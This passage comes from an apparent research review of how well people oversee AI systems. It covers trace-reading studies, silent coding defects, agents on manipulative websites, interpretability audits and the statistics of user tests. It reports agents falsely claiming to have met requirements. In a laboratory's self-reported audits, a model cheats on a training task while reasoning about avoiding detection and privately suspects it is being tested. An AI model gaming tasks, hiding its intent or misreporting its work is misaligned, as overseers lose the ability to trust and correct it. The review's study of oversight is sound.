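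For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the user to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half of the answers were wrong.

### What twelve participants can show

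Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported their results as Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations and was also used by Vaccaro and colleagues. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the standard trace and 230 seconds with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about 0.66 standard deviations. Correcting for small samples reduces this to 0.65, which the researchers report as −0.65 because the new interface took less time.

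By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A saving of 0.65 is therefore between medium and large, but its 95% confidence interval includes zero. It also covers only the errors that people found, which were not necessarily the same with both interfaces.

Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgments correct) to 77% (37 of 48), an effect size of g = 0.18 with a confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. Since 0.18 corresponds to four percentage points here, the interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 22. A medium improvement (g = 0.5, or about 12 points) is well within that range.

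The interval is wide because the study had only 12 participants, and each gave only four judgments per interface. One lucky guess changes a participant's score by 25 percentage points. The study was therefore too small to show whether the new interface affects accuracy.

The published averages give no sign that the new interface helped people catch more errors. They imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each of the two displays, the standard trace and the new interface. The two additional correct judgments with the new interface came from right answers, which participants rejected twice with the standard trace and never with the new interface.

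The new interface may also have made participants more confident in the errors they missed. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the standard trace and 4.8 with the new interface. The effect size (g) was 0.85, but its interval is again very wide (0.01 to 1.88).

The green ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers made them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. Presenting an unfaithful trace more clearly can make its false claims easier to believe.

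Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, though several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Redoing the task may have hidden a difference between the interfaces that would matter to a busier user.

### Defects that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when nothing prompts them to be suspicious. By contrast, a supervisor who is asked "Is this result correct?" already knows to look for a mistake.

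Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the Python programming language completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. Participants could move on only once the checks passed, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

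Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily noticed the visible failures, but do not give a rate. A rate would not be very informative, because the comment had already identified the fault. Other tasks had correct code, so they had no defect to detect.

The 39% is an average over six very different defects. Participants repaired a billing error 75% of the time, but only 8% repaired code that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. A different set of defects could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

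Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between three things that people might mean by oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked the agent's work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did to check it, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running a test.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and repaired the defect.

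Participants often felt confident in their oversight when it had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the debate experiment, by contrast, confidence was a useful signal, so an organisation would need to test whether it is informative for its own task before relying on it.

Behavioural oversight was also common. The next table shows how far participants got with the 71 silent defects:

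| Stage reached | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

(Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, one of them by reading the code.)

The largest drop-off was between participants who checked something and those who checked something relevant. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the code would return $50 instead of zero. Participants had to ask what could go wrong with a refund to think of that test. Many instead asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to examine.

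In five cases, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what the output meant. An aid that generates more tests would not solve that problem.

Participants with more programming skill repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

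Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught a silent defect (10.8 minutes) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful oversight.

### Whether a warning lasts

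Participants repaired 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. They were then told which of their solutions were wrong, and they repaired 51% in the second round. They were no more likely to check at all in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may have contributed to the improvement, since everyone received the feedback before the second round. The 28% is probably the better guide to what developers would catch when they haven't recently learned of a mistake.

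A visible failure might also act as a warning. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a single success may be enough to make people relax, though Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive. The 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

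### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

An agent can also go wrong because a website is designed to mislead visitors. Such design tricks, called dark patterns, include a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing and a form that makes optional registration look compulsory. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested whether human supervision protects people from these tricks.

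Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. They did not know the study was about manipulation. While watching, they could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task, which counted as disagreement.

People avoided an average of 72% of the 16 tricks when working alone and 85% when watching Operator. Avoidance was higher with Operator for ten tricks, the same for four and lower for two. Tang and colleagues write that 14 improved, which does not match their table. Only about 11 people faced each trick in each condition, so most of the differences for individual tricks are uncertain.

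The agent may deserve much of the credit. When the researchers had tested Operator without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On the 11, people avoided 90% by themselves and 98% when watching, which they could mostly achieve by leaving the agent alone. The five where Operator had stopped are the better test of the supervisor:

| Trick | Avoided alone | Avoided when watching |
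|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

People did better on four of these five, but not necessarily because they recognised the trick. They often skipped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Skipping counted as avoiding the trick, even though the user would have gone without the purchase or subscription.

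Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of tasks when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues think people concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons.

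Watching a recording is also easier than supervising a live agent in that reacting too late has no consequences, but harder in that the viewer can't take over and untick a box.

### Picking an answer, finding an error, repairing it and knowing when to look

The supervisor's task differs between these experiments, so their success rates are not comparable. A debate judge chooses between two answers, knowing that one is right. If one debater makes an obvious mistake, the judge can choose the other answer without understanding why it is correct. The supervisor of an agent usually gets only one result, with no alternative to compare it to.

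In the second and third trace studies, participants had to find an error but could give a correct verdict without fixing it. Fixing an error can be much harder than finding it. The three people who noticed the estimated aquarium ticket price still could not complete the comparison, and programmers tried but failed to fix four of the 30 silent defects they recognised. A test that ends when someone reports an error will therefore overestimate how many good results a person and an agent produce together.

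The hardest ability to test is knowing when to check an AI's work, because people in an experiment already know to pay attention. Half of the answers in the third trace study were wrong, and four of the six coding tasks began with a defect. Someone whose agent is usually right has less reason to check, and would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than these participants did.

Supervisors also don't have time to check everything. Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks, ten of them with a silent defect, and a thorough check of each task takes five minutes. Checking all of them would take almost 17 hours. If warnings flagged 40 tasks, including eight of the ten with defects, the supervisor could check those in three hours and 20 minutes. Even a perfect interface for reading traces would not save this time unless it also showed people which traces to open.

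Operator's requests for confirmation are a simple warning of this kind, and participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked. It is doubtful that they would still do so after a hundred requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that supervisors need. Experiments lasting about an hour cannot test this.

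## Observing and interviewing users at work

Researchers decide before an experiment who will use the tool, what participants will do with it and which questions they will answer. Observation and interviews can show whether those choices were realistic. For example, a radiographer might normally leave the heat map closed, or open it only to argue with a colleague. An experiment that puts the map in front of her won't reveal this.

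The experiments on agent traces, for example, assumed that supervisors look at traces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked for its reasoning. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long.

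The developers put more effort into the stages before and after the agent wrote code. They listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, split the work into pieces small enough to check, and reviewed the finished code. When reviewing, they often treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. A better trace might not help these developers much, but a display of where the code departed from the plan might.

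Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews date from summer 2025, so habits may have changed. A survey of 21 coding-agent users in *Hedwig* (2026) also suggests that people don't want to supervise continuously. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

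### Data scientists using tools built for them

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched data scientists use two popular tools meant to help them find problems in their data and models. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work. They then built six such problems into an exercise and watched 11 other data scientists at a large technology company work through it.

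The exercise used American census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had charts from SHAP. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so a chart can show exactly how the prediction changes with a characteristic such as age. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

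| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant characteristics | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
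| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. A data scientist could also answer the last two questions from general knowledge. The first four required participants to spot something odd in the data or the charts, and they did so in only 11 of 44 chances. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

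The recordings show how people missed the problems. One participant noticed the spike at 38 that the false ages produced in the age chart, but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence rating, although the test used the same altered data and so was not an independent check.

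Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others largely gave up on their tool when its charts did not explain enough. Many did not notice that the charts had different scales, so they misjudged how much each characteristic had contributed to a prediction.

### A larger survey with relabelled charts

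To see how common these reactions were, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Respondents saw finished charts made with the same data and tools, instead of exploring the data themselves. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the characteristics so that the least important appeared most important.

The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were not accepting everything they saw. But the researchers found no difference in how reasonable people thought the explanations were, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale. One respondent, who had seen the ordinary charts, reasoned that widowed people are more likely to inherit, and decided that the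 model was right to predict higher incomes for them.

Respondents also had to say what the axes of each chart represented. One axis always showed a score, such as a SHAP value, and few people could say what the score meant:

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one characteristic | Chart of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
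| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of those in the last row thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers.

This is a strict test, because someone can see which bar is longest without being able to define its units. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some people used heat maps successfully but described the pattern wrongly. On simpler multiple-choice questions about the charts, people who were more confident in their understanding tended to score higher (correlation 0.49). People with more machine-learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

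GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. The charts described different models, which may have contributed to the difference.

Kaur and colleagues had no group working without a tool, so they can't show that the charts made anyone worse at finding problems; participants might have missed the duplicate labels anyway. They also worked with unfamiliar data. A data scientist who had spent months with a company's records might have known at once that the original data did not contain so many 38-year-olds. The study is therefore closer to a realistic exercise than to observation of ordinary work. Its most valuable result is its record of the participants' reasoning, which a score alone would not have captured.

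### The information people look for and what they would do with it

Unlike data scientists, who want to find faults in a model, doctors and teachers mostly want to decide what to do about a patient or student. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five computer-science teachers what they would do with an AI system's explanations. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with advice from an AI, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Both groups thought aloud while looking at a mock-up of the screen, in interviews averaging 72 minutes.

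The researchers sorted the answers into 60 actions and 12 categories of information. Thirteen of the actions took place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and 17 took place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The remaining 30 were changes in the person's thinking, such as recognising an alternative treatment or deciding to trust the system more.

The information people mentioned most often came from outside the model. They wanted to see the AI's output next to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or the state's average test scores, and to know what colleagues had decided and how qualified those colleagues were. One doctor would have taken a pain specialist's rejection of the AI's advice more seriously than a junior doctor's. A teacher who saw that the model was 95% accurate wondered what happened to the other 5%.

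Attribution maps and lists of important features provide little of this. The fraud analysts similarly wanted explanations they could check against the rest of the order.

Participants did not distinguish between the model, its explanation and the rest of the screen, so their complaints may not be about the model. If a doctor says that "the system doesn't fit how I work", a developer may adjust the model when the doctor only wanted a way to message the pharmacist.

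The list of actions is a good source of ideas for later tests, but it doesn't show that any explanation works. The mock-up was not interactive, and the buttons and resources the researchers drew on it may have suggested some of the answers. They also didn't assess whether the actions would be correct. For example, an explanation that persuaded a doctor to trust a wrong dose would lead to one of the 60 actions, but it would also cause overreliance.

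Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found a similar interest in practical information. They reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an AI's output and act on it in their own work, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance scores. Clinicians also judged a system's value by whether it offered new insights relevant to the case, while developers judged it by how well it performed.

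This disagreement may help explain why developers produce explanations that clinicians don't need. It also affects who should choose the measures in an evaluation, because a developer could carefully test something no clinician wants to know.

Some of the clinicians' problems lay outside the tool. They largely relied on institutions to decide whether a system was trustworthy and who was accountable for it, but they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors. A clearer explanation would not settle who is responsible if a clinician overrules the AI and the patient gets worse. The reanalysis draws on the same 16 interviews as the original study, so the two are not independent evidence.

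### Eight tutors over three months

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months, whereas interviews usually record what someone thinks on one day. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

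One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The team also held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. None of the researchers taught the course, which probably made it easier for the tutors to complain.

The tutors could manage the workload but found the task repetitive, "boring" and disconnected from the students they were supposed to help. They mentioned the task less and less in the weekly meetings. They also didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. Mostly it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect the assistant.

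In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes, five to the interface and one to the assistant itself:

| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Popular, because tutors could pick more interesting conversations, though the work was still repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Popular, and one tutor said it created "a sense of community" |
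| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted continuing changes |
| Messages to students | Helped some tutors intervene more directly but did little to connect them with students, who could not reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |

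The questionnaire results only partly match those of the workshops. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood their task and its effects, and the eighth gave the same rating. But all except one rated the task as sociable as before or less so, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise involved. Another possibility is that tutors liked the page but hardly needed it, since they were already sharing anonymised conversations privately.

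The tutors received all six changes at once, had them for only about three weeks, and were nearing the end of a busy term. There was also no second group that kept the old interface, so we can't tell which changes, if any, caused the shift in ratings.

A bigger limitation is that the study measured the tutors' experience of the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The researchers argue that people will do oversight badly if the work is dull and seems pointless. That is plausible, but this study didn't test it, and the controlled tests of agent oversight were too short to do so. The filter might even have made oversight worse if tutors used it to avoid dull conversations that contained errors.

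Mistakes would have been hard to count because nobody had decided what the assistant should do. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. A program can show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues point out that someone responsible for the course has to choose the standard.

### Laboratories' reports of their own audits

Few outsiders can watch an AI company's staff examine a model before release, so most evidence about how staff use interpretability tools comes from the companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 names three tools that the company used to investigate the model's behaviour: activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features, and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output.

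Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes cases involving a fourth tool, the natural-language autoencoder, which Karvonen and colleagues also tested. One copy of a model describes the model's internal numbers in words, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but these can still contain false statements. Anthropic reports that some mention phrases that were not in the text the model had read.

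All of the following findings are self-reported:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic says the tool helped its researchers find the training data responsible.
- In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.
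- Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

The language case is the most convincing because researchers can check whether the training data could have caused the problem. But they might also have found the cause more simply, by noticing the unexpected Russian replies and searching the training data for English questions with Russian answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in four published cases, language models could guess the suggested cause without seeing the tool's output.

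It is harder to confirm that the model suspected a test, because an unstated suspicion doesn't appear in the transcript. The copy of the model that writes the descriptions may have inferred from the situation that it looked like a test, even if the original model was not thinking about this. The low rate in real conversations fits both explanations, since those conversations don't look like tests. Measuring how often a language model given only the transcript calls the same situations artificial would help distinguish the two.

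Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes rather than trusting single statements, and says it tries to confirm findings by other methods. One method is to intervene on the model. The system card describes tests in which the company suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. If the model then behaves worse, that is better evidence than a description alone that suspicion of being tested had affected its behaviour.

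Anthropic also ran an auditing game in which a model had a hidden motivation. Auditors without access to the training data discovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it. The case reports lack such a comparison. However, the motivation was planted, as in AuditBench, and most attempts with the tool still failed.

The system card states that Anthropic ran all the evaluations itself except where it names outside testers. The chapter containing the case studies names three, including the UK AI Security Institute, but lists their work separately, under evidence from the model's behaviour. Anthropic has released the tool's code and versions for several open models. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but they can't repeat the findings about Claude without access to its internal numbers.

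Companies also choose which cases to publish. Three successes in five investigations would be impressive, but three in 500 would suggest that the tool rarely justifies its cost, which Anthropic acknowledges is high.

### Small samples and unreliable accounts

Small studies are better at discovering that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is. If a problem affects a fifth of all users, the chance that at least one of n participants has it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 83% with eight people and 91% with 11. But four of the 11 data scientists noticed the false ages, a result compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 69%. These calculations assume a random sample of users, which volunteers from one company are not.

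Even honest accounts of work can be incomplete. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI and identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user had not wanted. They then surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Many did not remember relevant failures until they read a concrete example, so neither the posts nor unprompted memories reliably showed how often failures happened.

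The participants also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. This is a serious problem for interviews, because people can't report failures they didn't notice. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they read and approved every line of an agent's code. That may be true, but in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were usually confident in their code even when a silent defect remained.

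## How to design and read a user test

To test whether a tool helps people notice more mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are. Most published user studies are poor models for such a test. Pičulin and colleagues concluded from the 607 papers they reviewed that most studies lacked a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that their participants and tasks bore little resemblance to real users and their work. Most studies were also hard to reproduce and did not discuss their own limitations.

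Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 papers with user studies. In 88.2% of them, the researchers gave no reason for the number of participants, though even a shortage of money would have counted as one. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 88.1% reported no power analysis, which is a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

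Peters and Carman also found that 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about users or people in general, though a single loosely worded sentence was enough for a paper to count. Quantitative papers with broad conclusions had somewhat more participants than the others, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027) only after they excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review.

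A second review, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024), looked at where participants came from. It covers 206 papers from the same database search, so the two reviews are not independent. In 93.7% of the papers, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results, and 48.1% of the papers did not name the participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% had only participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and 70.1% still generalised more widely.

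Nobody knows how much cultural differences affect the way people respond to explanations of AI. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain someone's behaviour by their character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India and China refer more to circumstances and social roles. None of the 206 papers tested whether this difference carries over to explanations of AI. A company that sells a heat map worldwide needs to consider the issue, though a hospital that tests the same heat map on its own radiographers can probably ignore it.

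### The user, the decision and the participants

Suppose a company's AI agent processes invoices, and auditors check its finished work. For each invoice, an auditor either approves what the agent did or reports an error. A new tool highlights steps in the agent's trace that seem inconsistent with the documents. Auditors currently catch 40% of the errors, and the company hopes the tool will raise this to 55%.

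Such a precise description of the user and the action determines much of the test's design. Auditors approve or report, so the test should record which they do. The company can also ask them whether the highlights were clear, but their answers won't show whether the tool works.

Before testing the tool with auditors, the company should benchmark it on old cases with known errors. Suppose the tool highlights the faulty step in 30% of them. Auditors already catch 40% of errors without it, so if the tool is as likely to highlight the errors they miss as the ones they catch, it can raise the share caught by at most 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 percentage points. To gain 15 points, auditors would have to act on five out of every six highlights of errors they would otherwise have missed. Expecting that is optimistic, so the company should probably improve the tool first. Even with a high benchmark score, the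 company would still need the user test, because such scores have been a poor guide to how much people benefit.

A trial with stand-ins can come next. The AIhub article describes a summary-matching task that researchers designed with an expert in peer review. Involving such an expert is a sensible way to keep the important parts of the real job in the task.

The main test needs auditors, but specialists are expensive to recruit, so many studies use few or none. In computer security, *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning, found user studies in only 14% of the work it covered, with a median of eight participants. It reports that researchers often analyse the explanations themselves to save money. Researchers who designed a tool are bad substitutes for its users because they already know what its output is supposed to mean.

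If the company has to use substitutes, it should say which part of the auditors' job they can stand in for. Accounting students could show whether people understand the highlights, but not how many errors an experienced auditor would have caught without them. The company should also ask participants about relevant experience. Of the 152 papers in the sample-size review that presented their participants as laypeople, 70.4% gave no sign that the researchers had checked for a technical background, so some of those participants may have been programmers.

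### Choosing what to compare the tool with

Auditors who have the tool can be compared with auditors who have a placebo, rather than with auditors who have neither. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recommend placebos because they expect almost any explanation to do better than none in most cases, which makes a comparison with no explanation too easy to win. In their own experiments, placebos earned similar satisfaction ratings to useful explanations.

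A placebo version of the auditing tool could highlight the same number of steps as the real tool, chosen at random. If auditors catch as many errors with random highlights as with real ones, the tool probably helps by making them read the trace more slowly.

A user test with a placebo, such as random highlights, still needs a group without a tool. Random highlights can draw attention away from the real error, so auditors might do worse with them than with no tool. The real tool could then beat the placebo without improving on the auditors' normal practice.

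The company should also test the best simple alternative, such as a one-page checklist of the agent's usual mistakes or a language model told to look for errors in the trace. An elaborate tool that does no better than the checklist isn't worth buying. Every group should get the same amount of training and the same time per case. Otherwise, the test may show only that auditors do better after an hour of instruction.

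Each comparison needs another group of participants. If the company can afford only two groups, the second should work as the auditors would without the tool, using whatever checklists they already have. This comparison can't show why the tool works, but it can help the company decide whether to adopt it.

### Planting errors and measuring the response

The company has to know which cases contain errors, so it will probably plant some. It should copy them from mistakes the agent has made, and choose ones that the tool's developers have not seen. Developers who invent the errors may unintentionally choose the kinds their tool is good at finding. The errors also have to vary, because some are far easier to catch than others, as in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

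It is tempting to make half of the cases faulty, because this produces more data per hour. But it also makes the reports look far more trustworthy than they would be in practice. The table assumes that auditors catch 55% of errors and wrongly report 10% of correct cases:

| | Half of cases faulty | 5% of cases faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases, out of 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 550 | 55 |
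| False alarms | 100 | 190 |
| Share of reports that are right | 85% | 22% |

The auditors are equally good in both columns, but real auditors would probably also be less vigilant when errors are rare. The company can use arithmetic to correct the last row, but not to correct for this change in vigilance.

Detection and false alarms need to be measured separately because auditors can catch more errors just by reporting more cases. Suppose that auditors without the tool catch 40% of errors and wrongly report 10% of correct cases. A tool that only made them more willing to report cases, without helping them tell faulty cases from correct ones, could still raise detection to 55%. Under the standard statistical model of such judgments, false alarms would then rise to about 18%. Detection of 55% is therefore evidence that the tool improved their judgment only if false alarms stay clearly below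 18%.

The company should record how long every case takes, including those where the auditor missed the error. A tool that saves a minute on easy cases and adds ten on hard ones may not suit a busy office. The company should also record auditors' confidence separately for right and wrong judgments. If auditors become surer of their mistakes, they will be less likely to ask a colleague.

All of this gives researchers many chances to find an apparent success. With five independent measures and a 5% risk of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Before collecting data, the company should write down its main measure, how large an improvement would matter, the statistical test, and the rules for excluding participants. Exclusions can bias a result when they affect one group more than another, as they may have in the experiment with imaginary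 animals.

### Why 20 auditors are too few for a simple comparison

The number of auditors the company needs depends on how large an improvement it hopes to detect and how much risk it accepts of reporting a false effect or missing a real one. Peters and Carman note that researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that does. A two-sided test also allows for the possibility that the tool makes auditors perform worse.

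Suppose each auditor judges one faulty case, half of them with the tool. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the detection rate without the tool (0.40), p₂ is the rate with it (0.55), and p̄ is their average (0.475). The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives

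n = (1.96 × 0.706 + 0.84 × 0.698)² / 0.15² ≈ 173

The company therefore needs 173 people per group, or 346 in total. If the tool raised detection only to 50%, the effect would be a third smaller and the company would need about 388 people per group, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

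Few companies have 346 auditors. With 20 split into two groups of ten, we would expect four people to catch the error without the tool and five or six with it. Even if the tool worked as the company hoped, the chance of a significant result would be only about 10%, so a result of "no significant difference" would provide almost no information about the tool.

### Getting more from the same 20 people

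The company can give each auditor more cases. If each of them judges 24 faulty cases, a group of ten produces 240 judgments, which seems to be more than enough. But a careful auditor will catch more errors than a careless one throughout the test, so 24 judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment each from 24 people. The 240 are worth only

240 / (1 + (24 − 1) × ρ)

independent judgments, where ρ is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between people. If ρ is 0.1, this is 240 / 3.3, or about 73, well short of 173. An analysis that treats all 240 as independent will often find differences that are really due to which auditors ended up in which group.

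In a crossover design, every auditor works both with and without the tool, so the company can compare each person with themselves. It divides the cases into two sets of similar difficulty and randomly assigns five auditors to each row of this schedule:

| Auditors | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Set A with the tool | Set B without it |
| 6–10 | Set B with the tool | Set A without it |
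| 11–15 | Set A without the tool | Set B with it |
| 16–20 | Set B without the tool | Set A with it |

No auditor sees the same case twice. Half of the auditors start with the tool, so neither practice nor an unusually easy set of cases favours either condition overall. Several of the clinical experiments on explanations lacked this safeguard.

Suppose each set has 12 faulty cases and the tool's true benefit varies between auditors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of one auditor's measured benefit is then

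(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 12 + 0.10² ≈ 0.051

The first part is chance, since an auditor might catch seven errors on one day and five on another. The second part is the real difference between auditors. The square root of 0.051 is about 0.225. Dividing this by √20 gives a standard error of 5 points for the average benefit, and a 95% margin of error of about 10.5 points. The power is roughly 80%, so 20 auditors could replace 346, though each would have to review 24 faulty cases.

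The simplest way to account for the repeated measures is to subtract each auditor's detection rate without the tool from their rate with it, then analyse the 20 differences. A mixed-effects model is an alternative that also estimates how much the cases differ. This matters if the company wants to apply the result to new errors, since 24 faults are a small sample of everything an agent might do wrong. More judgments per auditor can't fully compensate for having few auditors. Even with an unlimited number of cases, the margin of error in this example would be almost 5 points.

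The company should report that margin along with the result. If the average gain is 15 points, the interval runs from about 4.5 to 25.5, which is good evidence that the tool helps but leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. If the gain is 8 points, the interval runs from −2.5 to 18.5. That range includes both no benefit and the full gain the company hoped for, so the company should call the result inconclusive.

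Crossover designs can make a tool look less useful than it is when the tool teaches its users something. An auditor who learns from the highlights that the agent often misreads dates will keep checking dates after the tool is gone, which raises the score without the tool. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem, but it means comparing two groups of ten again.

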